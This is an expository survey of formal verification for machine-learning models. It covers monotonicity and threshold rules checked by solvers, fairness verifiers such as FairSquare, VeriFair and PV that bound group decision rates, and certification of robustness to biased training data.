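Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied a solver to predictions about land rather than people. In lateral spreading, an earthquake liquefies the soil and the ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or another open face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and lateral spreading occurred at 42% of them. Each site has four features: depth to groundwater in metres (w), distance to the nearest open face in kilometres (d), slope in per cent (s), and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking, as a multiple of gravity (a).

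| Rule | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Water table | if w > 5, then f ≤ 0 | threshold |
| Shaking | if a₁ ≤ a₂, then f(w, d, s, a₁) ≤ f(w, d, s, a₂) | monotonicity |
| Distance | if d > 2.5 and a < 0.35, then f ≤ 0 | compound |
| Flat ground | if s < 0.1, d > 2.5 and a < 0.35, then f ≤ 0 | compound |

The flat-ground rule applies the distance rule only to flat ground, so any model that obeys the distance rule also obeys this one. Kumar included it to test whether a model that breaks the distance rule still does so where spreading is least plausible.

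A decision tree translates directly into if-then-else formulas. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees:

- if w < 2.5, tree 1 gives 0.3 when a < 0.42 and 0.5 otherwise; if w ≥ 2.5, it gives −0.1 when a < 0.42 and 0.05 otherwise;
- tree 2 gives 0.2 if d < 1 and −0.3 otherwise.

To test the water-table rule, the solver searches for a site with w > 5 and a total above zero. Tree 1 can then contribute only −0.1 or 0.05. With strong shaking and a nearby riverbank, the total is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the solver returns *sat* and a counterexample such as w = 5.5, d = 0.5 and a = 0.45.

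The real model had 100 trees with 2,380 end points and was 82.5% accurate. The solver found a violation of every rule, each within a second. To avoid rounding errors, Kumar converted the formula's numbers to the model's 32-bit precision and ran each counterexample through the model itself.

Kumar proposes a loop in which the developer trains a model for accuracy, collects counterexamples from the solver, retrains with constraints chosen to remove them, and runs the solver again. The training programs can enforce monotonicity while they build the trees, but not threshold or compound rules. Besides boosted trees, Kumar tested explainable boosting machines, which are additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

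| Model | Accuracy | Water table | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Boosted trees, monotone in three features | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| Additive model | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Additive model, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| Additive model, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

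Proving the shaking rule for the monotone boosted trees took 480 seconds using two copies of the whole model. Kumar then checked each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in all. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either. But a tree that fails this check does not prove that the model breaks the rule, since the sum can be monotone even when some of its trees are not.

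Reading the additive models' curves is not enough to show that they obey the groundwater rule. In the unconstrained model, deep groundwater lowered the score, but the solver found a site at the five-metre limit where closeness to a riverbank, slope and shaking outweighed that effect, and the model predicted spreading with a probability of 84%. Constraining all four features to be monotonic nearly solved the problem. The remaining counterexample had groundwater at 5.003 metres and a probability of 50.3%. Monotonicity makes the score fall with depth, but does not guarantee that it drops below zero by five metres.

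That last violation looks easy to fix. Kumar mentions limiting the model's output as a future extension. Capping the score at zero wherever groundwater is deeper than five metres would satisfy the water-table rule and leave the other three proofs intact.

Kumar also trained 33 variants of these models, and none was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. For most of them, the evidence of compliance covers only the shaking rule and comes from 120 sampled profiles. It therefore does not prove that the constrained variants, which were 67% to 71% accurate, obey all four rules.

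### What feature rankings and test grids miss

Many developers inspect models with SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Kumar applied it to a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, where the boosted trees predicted spreading with 91% confidence. Distance added 1.67 to the score, shaking 0.61 and slope 0.52, while groundwater subtracted only 0.12. SHAP thus ranked groundwater last, even though it should have ruled out spreading. An engineer would see a plausible explanation based on distance, shaking and slope.

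SHAP correctly showed that groundwater had little influence on the prediction, which was the model's flaw. An engineer can recognise this as a flaw only if they know that groundwater should have mattered more, and the rule makes that knowledge explicit. A SHAP plot of many sites did reveal the problem with shaking, but it could not show that a corrected model was free of that problem.

Testing on a grid also missed a violation of the distance rule. Kumar evaluated the boosted trees at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points in 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occupied a strip only five metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the open face. A violation that small, with a predicted probability of 54%, may matter little in practice.

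### Certifying that a neural network is monotone

For a neural network to be monotonic in a feature, its score must never fall as the feature rises, so the slope must not be negative anywhere in the input domain. Suppose a model scores risk as max(0, 2x) − max(0, 3x − 3), where x is the number of prior offences. The slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂, where each z is 1 if its neuron is active and 0 if not. For x between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the slope is 2. Above 1, both are active and the slope is −1, so a person with three prior offences gets a lower score than a person with one.

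In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use mixed-integer programming to find a network's smallest slope over all possible inputs. If this slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. They train a network with a penalty for negative slopes, run the check, and multiply the penalty by ten if the network fails. For deeper networks, they divide the layers into pairs and require each pair to be monotone. With 100 neurons in the first layer, a check took less than four seconds.

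An informal check can easily miss a violation. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS with such a penalty and examined one person's record. The score never fell when they increased any one of the four criminal-history features alone. Yet the network gave a higher score to an otherwise identical record with lower values on several of those features. Checking one feature at a time is enough only if the check covers every point in the domain.

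Some networks need no search because their design makes them monotone. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) defines one that uses the absolute value of every weight. This leaves no weight negative, so if no neuron's output falls when its input rises, a higher input can never lower the final score. However, a ReLU network of this kind can only represent curves that get steeper, so it cannot learn an effect that levels off. Newer designs add other types of neuron to avoid this.

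### How often ordinary networks break the rules

*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) reports measurements of violations in credit, health, income and criminal-justice models. The study covered federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Alif and Afrin carried out 1,320 training runs across six tasks. They estimated the share of the input domain that violated at least one rule by checking slopes at 10,000 random points within the range of each feature. The table gives the results for ordinary networks.

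| Task | Features with a rule | Share of input domain | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | prior offences, three juvenile counts | 87% | 61% |
| Heart disease, four hospitals | age, blood pressure, two exercise measures | 50% | 49% |
| ACS Income, ten US states | education, working hours | 26% | 5% |
| Adult, income | education, working hours, capital gains | 26% | 5% |
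| Synthetic data | two features | 12% | 10% |
| German Credit | loan length, loan amount | 7% | 2% |

Networks trained on pooled data also broke the rules, over 49% of the domain on Adult, so federated training was not the cause. More training increased the federated networks' violations, which on Adult grew from 19% of the domain after two rounds to 34% after 40, although AUC had peaked after six. Many of the violations were slight. Counting only clearly wrong slopes reduced the figure to 46% for COMPAS and 0.4% for German Credit.

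Taking random pairs of real people and counting how often the person with more prior offences gets the lower score does not measure monotonicity, because the two people differ in other ways too. Suppose a model's score is the number of prior offences, plus 10 for anyone under 25. A 40-year-old with three prior offences scores 3, and a 20-year-old with one scores 11. The pair looks like a violation, but the model is monotone because an additional offence always raises a person's score. Alif and Afrin prove that even for a perfectly monotone model, the share of such pairs that look like violations can come arbitrarily close to half if other features have enough influence.

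The random-pair shortcut was also misleading in practice. On Adult, networks that were monotone by construction had the same random-pair rate as ordinary ones, and some of the networks with the best rates violated the rules almost everywhere. Training against the random-pair measure lowered AUC by as much as 0.26 and, at its strongest setting, raised violations on the heart data from 50% of the domain to 87%.

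Penalising wrong slopes worked much better, especially when the penalty was applied at points drawn from the whole domain as well as from the training records. In the most effective version, the central server searched for violations and sent them to the participants as extra training points. Statistical bounds then put the remaining violations below 0.2% of the domain for each network, with 95% confidence.

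Even these networks could not pass verification. Alif and Afrin checked 51 combinations of network and rule for each method, limiting the exact search to 30 seconds per rule. They certified every network that was monotone by construction and none of the others. For the best penalty method, they found genuine counterexamples in 63% of cases and reached no answer in the rest, which might yield proofs with more time. Liu and colleagues did certify ordinary networks, but they had trained them specifically to pass.

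### Why the rules cost accuracy in one study and not in another

Alif and Afrin found that neither penalising wrong slopes nor building the network to be monotone measurably reduced AUC. In 29 of 30 comparisons, they established that AUC stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary network's. Kumar's boosted trees, however, lost 13 percentage points of accuracy.

They differ partly because they measured different things. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff. On COMPAS, the networks that were monotone by construction kept their AUC but flagged fewer people at the standard cutoff. Their F1 score, which combines the share of reoffenders flagged with the share of flagged people who reoffend, fell from 0.51 to 0.41. Alif and Afrin suggest choosing a new cutoff but did not test this.

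The data probably matter more. Kumar's models had only four features, and the most restricted versions constrained three or four of them. All the sites came from one earthquake, in which peak acceleration ranged only from 0.33 to 0.57. The level of shaking may therefore have served as a proxy for a site's district and soil, which the models had no other information about. That would explain why making the additive model monotone in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by almost ten points. If so, the accuracy it lost might not have carried over to another earthquake.

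Alif and Afrin also chose rules that suited their data. They wrote no rule for age on the Adult dataset, because income rises and then falls over a lifetime, and they warn that a mistaken rule reduces accuracy.

Other results suggest that Kumar's loss is unusual. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five credit datasets. On the two largest, with about 150,000 and one million borrowers, the constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2%. The average loss was between 0.6% and 0.9%, depending on the software, and on German Credit one program did better with the constraints. The effect on calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual default rates) varied more.

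### Rules that express ethics

A monotonicity rule can also express how people ought to be treated. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose that a model should not penalise good attributes, and that it should favour the less fortunate when nothing else distinguishes two people. They call these rules deontological because the rules restrict how a model may respond to a person, whatever the overall results, whereas group statistics measure the consequences of a model's decisions. Unlike individual fairness, Wang and Gupta's rules allow unequal treatment in the direction the rules specify.

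One neural network predicted who would pass the US bar exam from undergraduate grades and scores on the law school admission test (LSAT). If a law school had used it to choose students, an applicant with an LSAT score of 15 would have done better with a grade average of 2.7 than with 3.5. In data on Taiwanese credit cards, an unconstrained additive model rated people five or six months behind on their payments as safer than those two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were of people three or more months behind, so noise had shaped that part of the curve.

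Wang and Gupta applied rules meant to favour the less fortunate to 619,327 requests from teachers for classroom funding. The rules required that, all else equal, a project never rank lower because its school was poorer or because it reached more students. The AUC on test data stayed at 0.746. Such rules limit differences between groups without removing them.

When a model must follow an ethical rule, a drop in measured accuracy may mean the rule is working. For example, if employers in the training data marked down older applicants, a rule that more experience never lowers an applicant's score will make the model's predictions differ from those decisions. The test data contain the same prejudice, so these differences may count as errors. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that their method does not suit unordered inputs such as photographs or addresses, and that proxies can still cause indirect discrimination.

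### When the rule itself is doubtful

The view assumes the experts are right, which is not always clear. Alif and Afrin describe some of their heart-disease rules as judgments on which hospitals may differ. In the pneumonia data, the additive model's risk curve dipped for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues thought in 2015 that the model had probably fitted noise, but they also raised the possibility that people who reach that age are unusually robust. Caruana later removed the dip by enforcing monotonicity, which erased a true finding if the dip was real.

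A wrong threshold or compound rule can do more damage than a wrong rule about direction, because it dictates the prediction itself. Kumar set the groundwater limit at five metres, although earlier research had found that surface effects become negligible below three or four metres. Kumar also warns that the limits for Christchurch may not suit other places. A lender that adopted a similar cutoff would fix the outcome for every applicant beyond it.

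The rule that more prior offences never lower the predicted risk is the hardest case. Liu and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, and Alif and Afrin adopted it from them but warned that the record of prior offences may reflect biased policing. Suppose two people have committed the same offences, but one lives where police make more arrests and has three offences on record instead of one. If their files otherwise match, a model that obeys the rule can never rate the more heavily policed person as the lower risk.

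The rule would still allow the model to give both people the same score. But if the labels also depend on who gets arrested, the trained model will probably score the second person higher. A solver could then correctly prove that the model obeys the rule, even though uneven policing had raised that person's score. The proof takes the number of recorded offences as given, so it cannot show whether that number reflects a person's conduct or how closely the police watch them.

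## The view that groups must fare comparably in a stated population

A model that predicts reoffending passes the checks described so far if it never receives a defendant's race and its score rises with every extra prior offence. It could still rate one racial group as high-risk twice as often as another, for instance because police record more offences in that group's neighbourhoods. Comparing pairs of defendants who differ only in race would not reveal this gap, which appears only when decisions are counted across many people. A third set of researchers therefore verifies decision rates across groups.

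The case for comparing groups is that discrimination is often a pattern. One refusal shows little about an employer, since it may have a good explanation. If the same employer hires 20% of majority applicants and 5% of minority applicants, the explanation has to cover the whole difference. Withholding the protected attribute from a model satisfies the strict form of individual fairness. Boetius and colleagues consider this constraint insufficient, and they cite earlier research that found withholding the attribute inadequate and sometimes harmful.

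A rate depends on who applies, so a verifier needs a population model, meaning a probability distribution for how common each kind of applicant is. The resulting proof holds only for that population.

### The ratio and the people it counts

Demographic parity requires the two groups to receive the favourable decision at similar rates. Most verifiers state it as a ratio:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ γ

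The usual value of γ is 0.8, which comes from a US guideline on hiring. The loan model from the first section approved 60% of one group and 40% of the other when incomes were spread evenly. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, so the model fails.

This formula has only a lower limit, so a model that favours the disadvantaged group by any margin passes. Adding an upper limit makes the formula symmetrical. The result also depends on which decision the analyst counts. If a lender approves 90% of women and 95% of men, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, but the lender refuses women twice as often as men.

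Another version, called equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among qualified people. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender approves exactly those 90 people. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 0.5, which fails demographic parity, but among qualified applicants it is 1. This test requires the analyst to decide who is qualified, and labels from past decisions may be biased. Other definitions compare error rates, and some of them conflict.

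### A hiring program that never reads ethnicity

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, introduced FairSquare, an early verifier for these ratios. It takes two programs as input. The first generates random applicants and serves as the population model. In the paper's main example, it works as follows:

- ethnicity is a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and anyone above 10 (about 16% of people) belongs to the protected minority;
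- college rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where a lower number is better, and the program adds 5 for members of the minority;
- years of experience have mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

The second program makes the hiring decision without reading ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. A graduate of the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience.

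Under these distributions, the program hires about 18.6% of the majority and 9.0% of the minority, a ratio of 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for this example, and FairSquare proved that the program falls short of it. The program fails because of the weight it gives college rank, which makes the minority's five-place disadvantage equivalent to five fewer years of experience for each member.

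They then changed the score to five times the years of experience minus college rank. FairSquare proved that the new program passes. It hires about 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority, a ratio of 0.95.

The new program also hires more than four times as many people, which accounts for about half of the improvement. When nearly everyone gets a job, the ratio of hiring rates is bound to be close to 1. If the employer raised the cutoff until the program again hired 18.6% of the majority, it would hire about 13% of the minority. The ratio would then be about 0.72, too low to pass even with a threshold of 0.8.

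### Bounding a probability with boxes

To find the majority's hiring rate, FairSquare has to add up the probability of every combination of rank and experience that leads to a job. On a graph of the two, those combinations form a region with a slanted edge, and no general formula gives the probability inside such a shape. The probability inside a rectangle is easy to calculate when the inputs are drawn independently, because it is the chance that the rank falls between two limits multiplied by the chance that the experience does.

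FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes that don't overlap. Every box inside it raises the lower bound on the hiring rate. Boxes in the region of refusals lower the upper bound. Six boxes already give a rough answer for the original program:

| College rank | Years of experience | Decision | Share of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | any | hired | 2.3% |
| 5 to 15 | over 10 | hired | 6.8% |
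| 15 to 20 | over 15 | hired | 2.4% |
| over 15 | up to 10 | refused | 42.1% |
| over 20 | 10 to 15 | refused | 23.6% |
| over 25 | 15 to 20 | refused | 6.8% |

The first three boxes show that the program hires at least 11% of the majority, and the last three show that it hires at most 28%. Smaller boxes along the slanted edge bring these bounds closer to the true figure of 18.6%.

FairSquare uses the SMT solver Z3 to find the boxes. It writes the limits of a box as unknowns, and Z3 searches for values such that every point between them leads to the same decision. FairSquare then adds a condition that the next box must not overlap this one. With only these conditions, Z3 might return boxes so small or so far from the average applicant that they contain almost no probability. To prevent this, FairSquare approximates each bell curve with a few flat steps, which linear arithmetic can handle,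 and requires a minimum amount of probability along each side of the box. When no such box is left, it lowers the minimum. FairSquare uses the approximation only to guide the search and computes each box's probability from the real curve, so the bounds remain valid.

Checking the ratio against a threshold doesn't require exact rates. If the minority's rate is between 8% and 10% and the majority's is between 17% and 20%, the ratio lies between 0.40 and 0.59, which proves that the model fails a threshold of 0.9. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge on the true values, so the method eventually reaches an answer unless the ratio exactly equals the threshold.

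Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues pointed out in an earlier paper, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), that the boxes can serve as a certificate. An outside party can recompute the boxes' probabilities and check that the boxes lie in the right regions, without repeating the search. But a failed ratio has no counterexample like those that made individual fairness easy to explain. The paper acknowledges that it may be hard to show a user why a program accepts 40% of the minority and 70% of the majority, since the reason may depend on infinitely many inputs.

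### The same program in three populations

In the main experiment of the 2017 paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small models on the Adult income data to predict high or low incomes. They imagined an employer using the models to set salaries, and asked whether women would get the high salary at least 85% as often as men. They also made versions of two models adjusted to favour women, then checked all 13 against three population models fitted to the same dataset. The first treated all attributes as independent. The second was a Bayesian network, which describes how the distribution of one attribute depends on the value of another. The third added a rule to this network that nobody can have more years of education than years of age.

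| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with the age rule | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The four original decision trees never read sex, and FairSquare proved all four fair under independence. It could hardly have done otherwise. If no input is related to sex, a program that ignores sex must treat the two groups alike. Once the population model included correlations, three of the four trees failed. (For the largest tree, the paper's text and its table disagree about one of the results, but a later verifier found it unfair under both networks.)

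The paper prints the code of a linear classifier whose result depends on the population model. Nearly all its weight is on capital gains, so before any adjustment it predicts a high income for anyone with gains above about $3,840. Under the independent model, 35% of women and 35% of men are above that cutoff. In the Bayesian networks, women's gains average $568 and men's $1,329, which puts 25% of women and 38% of men above it. The ratio of women's share to men's therefore falls from 1 to 0.66 for the same classifier.

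Albarghouthi and colleagues lowered this classifier's cutoff for women to about $1,920. This raises the ratio in the networks to about 1.03 and reduces accuracy on the training data only from 79% to 78%. Under the independent model, the adjusted classifier gives the high prediction to 45% of women and 35% of men. FairSquare also counts this as fair, because its constraint sets no upper limit on the ratio.

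These population models are doubtful. They draw capital gains from a bell curve so wide that about 45% of the people it generates have negative gains, even though a separate variable records capital losses. A proof of the ratio applies only to these modelled populations. The paper also tested a version restricted to qualified applicants and got similar results, but it defined "qualified" as being over 18, so the test is little evidence of how a serious definition of merit would change the results.

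Small errors in a population model can also change the verdict. In the hiring example, the minority's colleges rank five places lower on average. If the true difference were two places, the original program's ratio would be about 0.76, and if it were one place, about 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8, the program would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

### Who should supply the population model

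A company that writes its own population model can choose one under which its program passes the fairness test. The 2016 paper proposes that a government agency publish the model instead, for example from census data. Every organisation using an algorithm for consequential decisions such as hiring would then measure the algorithm's fairness against the same model. An official model could also represent people missing from a company's own records, which is one of the paper's reasons for preferring a distribution to a dataset.

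The proposal fits some decisions better than others. A benefits agency deals with something close to the general population, but the people who apply to a law firm or for a mortgage are not a random sample of a census. Albarghouthi and colleagues note that a mortgage program may be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another. A census also lacks many of the inputs that employers use, such as interview scores, so someone would have to estimate how those inputs relate to race and sex.

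The agency would also have to choose the form of the model, and that choice can change the result. In the experiment above, the independent model and the Bayesian networks came from the same data but led to opposite results for six classifiers. A public model would at least let critics examine the choice and dispute it.

### Sampling with a bound on the error

A rate is an average, so a random sample can estimate it. Sampling is less suited to the earlier constraints, because a violation confined to a strip five metres wide disproves a domain rule, yet a sample will probably miss it. A violation that small barely affects a rate. VeriFair, the verifier that Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) present in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, therefore uses sampling. It draws people from the population model, runs the classifier on them, and stops when the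 estimated rates are accurate enough to decide whether their ratio satisfies the constraint.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Standard formulas bound the error for a sample size fixed in advance, but the required size depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold, which nobody knows beforehand. If the program checks after every new person and stops as soon as the answer looks clear, each check is another chance to stop on a fluke. VeriFair uses a bound that remains valid however often it checks. After n samples, the estimated rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where

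ε = √[(0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n]

Suppose the analyst allows a total error probability of one in ten billion, split between the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group, ε is 4.2 percentage points. If the estimates are 30% and 50%, the true ratio is at most 34.2/45.8, or 0.75, so the classifier fails a threshold of 0.8. With a million people in each group, ε falls to 0.42 points.

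At that error level, VeriFair decided all 39 of FairSquare's problems, each in under 200 seconds. FairSquare, which Bastani and colleagues reran for comparison, timed out on four. VeriFair was slower than FairSquare on nine problems, mostly small ones. VeriFair only needs to run the classifier, not translate it into logic, so the classifier's internal structure doesn't matter.

Bastani and colleagues tested a network that recognises sketches of dogs. A second network generated sketches in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. Together the two networks had about 16 million parameters, compared with 37 for FairSquare's largest network. The researchers used VeriFair to check whether the classifier recognised dogs in the foreign sketches at least 85% as often as in the American ones. VeriFair took about ten minutes to find that it did not, since the true ratio was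 near 0.59. When the researchers moved the threshold to 0.59, VeriFair had no answer after 96 hours.

They also tried a causal version of the constraint, which compares men's chance of a job offer with the chance women would have if some accepted factor, such as education, were distributed as it is among men. Three of FairSquare's classifiers passed, including two that had failed the ratio test. Education may explain little of this, because it is almost identical for men and women in that population model. The causal test also uses the difference between rates rather than their ratio. If the researchers allowed a difference of 15 percentage points, just as they allowed a 15% shortfall in their other tests, a classifier with rates of 25% and 38% would pass the causal test but fail the ratio test.

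VeriFair is not strictly sound, because it could report a pass when the ratio fails. For a known population model, a one-in-ten-billion chance of error is hard to object to, and it is surely smaller than the chance that the population model is wrong. Boetius and colleagues still prefer bounds that are certain to hold, because they think high-risk uses require them. Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can also work without a population model by sampling real applicants as they arrive, though an unfair classifier would then stay in service until enough people had passed through it.

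### Why counting is harder than searching

Counting all the applicants a model approves can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of 50 sets of conditions, such as "owns a home and has no debts". Anyone who meets the conditions in a single set is an approved applicant, so finding one is simple. But a full count must include each person only once, even if they meet several sets, and the sets can overlap in an enormous number of ways.

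Such counting problems belong to a class called #P. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody has found such a method. Computing the volume of a region with flat sides is #P-hard, as Albarghouthi and colleagues note in the 2016 paper. Counting the inputs on which a neural network gives a particular output is also #P-hard, and verifying a rate includes that task as a special case. Hardness describes only the worst case, and many practical instances are easier.

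Some verifiers use solvers designed for such questions. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) turns the problem into stochastic satisfiability, in which some variables take random values with stated probabilities. The solver computes how likely the formula is to be true, not just whether it can be. It can also choose the values of other variables to maximize or minimize that probability.

This view suits a comparison of many groups at once. In *Fairness Verification in Machine Learning*, Ghosh explains the method by dividing the lowest approval rate of any group by the highest. For a small decision tree about health insurance, the rates are 43% for people aged 40 or over and 46% for younger people, so the ratio is 0.93. Ghosh and colleagues present the ability to handle compound groups, such as older women, as an advantage over FairSquare and VeriFair. Bastani and colleagues had described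 handling several groups as a straightforward extension of VeriFair, with one ratio for each group.

The same researchers' second tool, FVGM, verifies linear classifiers, which add up points and approve anyone above a cutoff. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* that earlier verifiers modelled correlations between inputs too crudely to be accurate, and they use a Bayesian network instead. Their method goes through the inputs one at a time and keeps the probability of each possible running total. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, but if each is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are at most 301 possible totals. This advantage disappears if the points need many decimal places, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness result.

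### Splitting the population until the ratio is settled

For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues combined FairSquare's idea of bounding a probability with the branch-and-bound methods of ordinary verifiers. Their algorithm, called PV, starts with the whole input space as a single box and knows only that the approval rate is between 0 and 100%. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the boxes that contain the most probability.
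2. Compute bounds on the network's output for each of them.
3. If a box is certain to lead to approval, add its probability to the lower bound on the rate. If it is certain to lead to refusal, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Split each remaining box in two, along the input that a quick estimate suggests will tighten the bounds most.

After every round, PV works out the range of possible ratios and stops when the range is entirely above or below the threshold. The loan model from the first section, with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 10, needs four rounds of splitting:

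| Narrowest boxes | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wide | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | unknown |
| 5 wide | 50% to 100% | 0% to 50% | 0 to 1 |
| 2.5 wide | 50% to 75% | 25% to 50% | 0.33 to 1 |
| 1.25 wide | 50% to 62.5% | 37.5% to 50% | 0.60 to 1 |
| 0.625 wide | 56.25% to 62.5% | 37.5% to 43.75% | 0.60 to 0.78 |

The last range is below 0.8, so the model provably fails, although neither rate is known exactly. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, and that it reaches an answer whenever the ratio doesn't exactly equal the threshold, given suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the implementation doesn't correct for rounding errors.

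PV is fast because it replaces FairSquare's solver calls with bounds that it can compute quickly and for many boxes at once. On FairSquare's neural networks, the median time fell from 44 seconds to 4, and PV solved four problems on which FairSquare ran out of time. The largest gain was on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool on better hardware. PV also saves time by stopping at bounds instead of computing an exact figure. For one of the aircraft networks, an exact counting program took almost nine hours to find that 1.43% of inputs were unsafe, while PV had narrowed the figure to between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour.

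FairSquare's networks have at most three inputs, so Boetius and colleagues created a harder test, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the constraint is demographic parity between men and women. The smallest version has sex as its only input. The largest has eight inputs, including age, education and working hours, and uses a Bayesian network as the population model. The researchers compared PV with a program that tries every combination.

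| Inputs | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | trying every combination is faster |
| 4 | 38,000 | PV is faster |
| 7 | – | PV finishes in less than 30 minutes |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | PV exceeds the one-hour limit |

These networks had ten neurons, and the runs used a desktop computer without a graphics processor. With four inputs, the researchers also tried networks of up to 10,000 neurons, and the running time hardly changed. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple boundaries between high and low incomes. So far, the number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons does, and the German Credit dataset has 20 inputs.

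## The view that the training data must be part of the proof

The constraints described so far apply to a finished model, whatever records it learned from. Some researchers think this overlooks the training data, where much discrimination begins. Suppose a company's managers underrated the staff of one department because most of them were women, and the company trains a promotion model on those ratings. The model learns to mark down everyone in that department. It never receives an employee's sex, so it satisfies the strict form of individual fairness, but it repeats the managers' prejudice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the British Medical Journal, which likewise noted that the medical school program of the 1980s added no bias of its own.

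Comparing groups doesn't solve the problem if the comparison relies on the same records. For example, developers usually check predictions of reoffending against later arrests, since nobody can observe every offence. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found that even small biases in such labels can cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness analysis. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a model trained on biased history may inherit the bias along with "a false claim of fairness".

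Biased records usually cannot be corrected before training, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. One can instead ask whether a particular person's decision would have been the same if the biased records had been correct. A proof that it would have been the same has to cover every set of records that might have been wrong.

### Stating how the data may be wrong

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, turned this question into a constraint. Two of the three had also worked on FairSquare. The analyst begins with a bias model, a stated assumption about how the training data may be wrong. It turns the actual dataset into a set of datasets that might have existed without the bias. There are three basic kinds:

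- **Missing records:** up to m people are absent from the data, so the set includes every dataset with up to m records added.
- **Wrong labels:** up to l people have the wrong label, so the set includes every dataset with up to l labels changed.
- **Fake records:** up to k records should not be there, so the set includes every dataset with up to k records removed. This also covers a company that collected too much data about men.

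An analyst can target a bias model at one group. For example, the bias model "up to ten women were wrongly rejected" allows changes only to women's labels, and only from rejection to acceptance. The analyst can also combine bias models, for instance by adding that up to five Black men are missing from the data.

Let T be the actual dataset, B(T) the set of possible datasets, and h_T′ the model that the training program produces from a dataset T′. The prediction for a person x is robust if h_T′(x) is the same label for every T′ in B(T). This definition compares one person's treatment under models trained on similar datasets, whereas individual fairness compares the treatment of similar people under one model.

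Training a model on every possible dataset and comparing the results is rarely feasible. If up to 1% of 1,000 women may have the wrong label, there are more than 10²³ possible datasets, and each would need its own model. If records may be missing, and an attribute such as income can take any value, the number of datasets is infinite.

### One possibly wrongful rejection

Meyer and colleagues explain their method with nine past job applicants, who scored 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a test. The company hired those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9. A decision tree with a single split separates the applicants who scored 3 or less from those who scored more. The company hired four of the five people in the higher group. Since this is more than half, the tree recommends hiring anyone who scores above 3.

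Now suppose one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected. Two of the rejected applicants were Black, with scores of 1 and 8, so there are three possible datasets.

| Dataset | Hired, score of 3 or less | Hired, score above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Applicant with a score of 1 hired | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Applicant with a score of 8 hired | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

The best split is at 3 in all three cases. For a new applicant with a score of 7, the proportion therefore lies between 0.8 and 1. This is above one half, so the decision to hire stands whether or not the company wrongly rejected someone. A new applicant with a score of 2 is on the other side of the split, where the proportion lies between 0 and 0.25, so that person's rejection is robust too.

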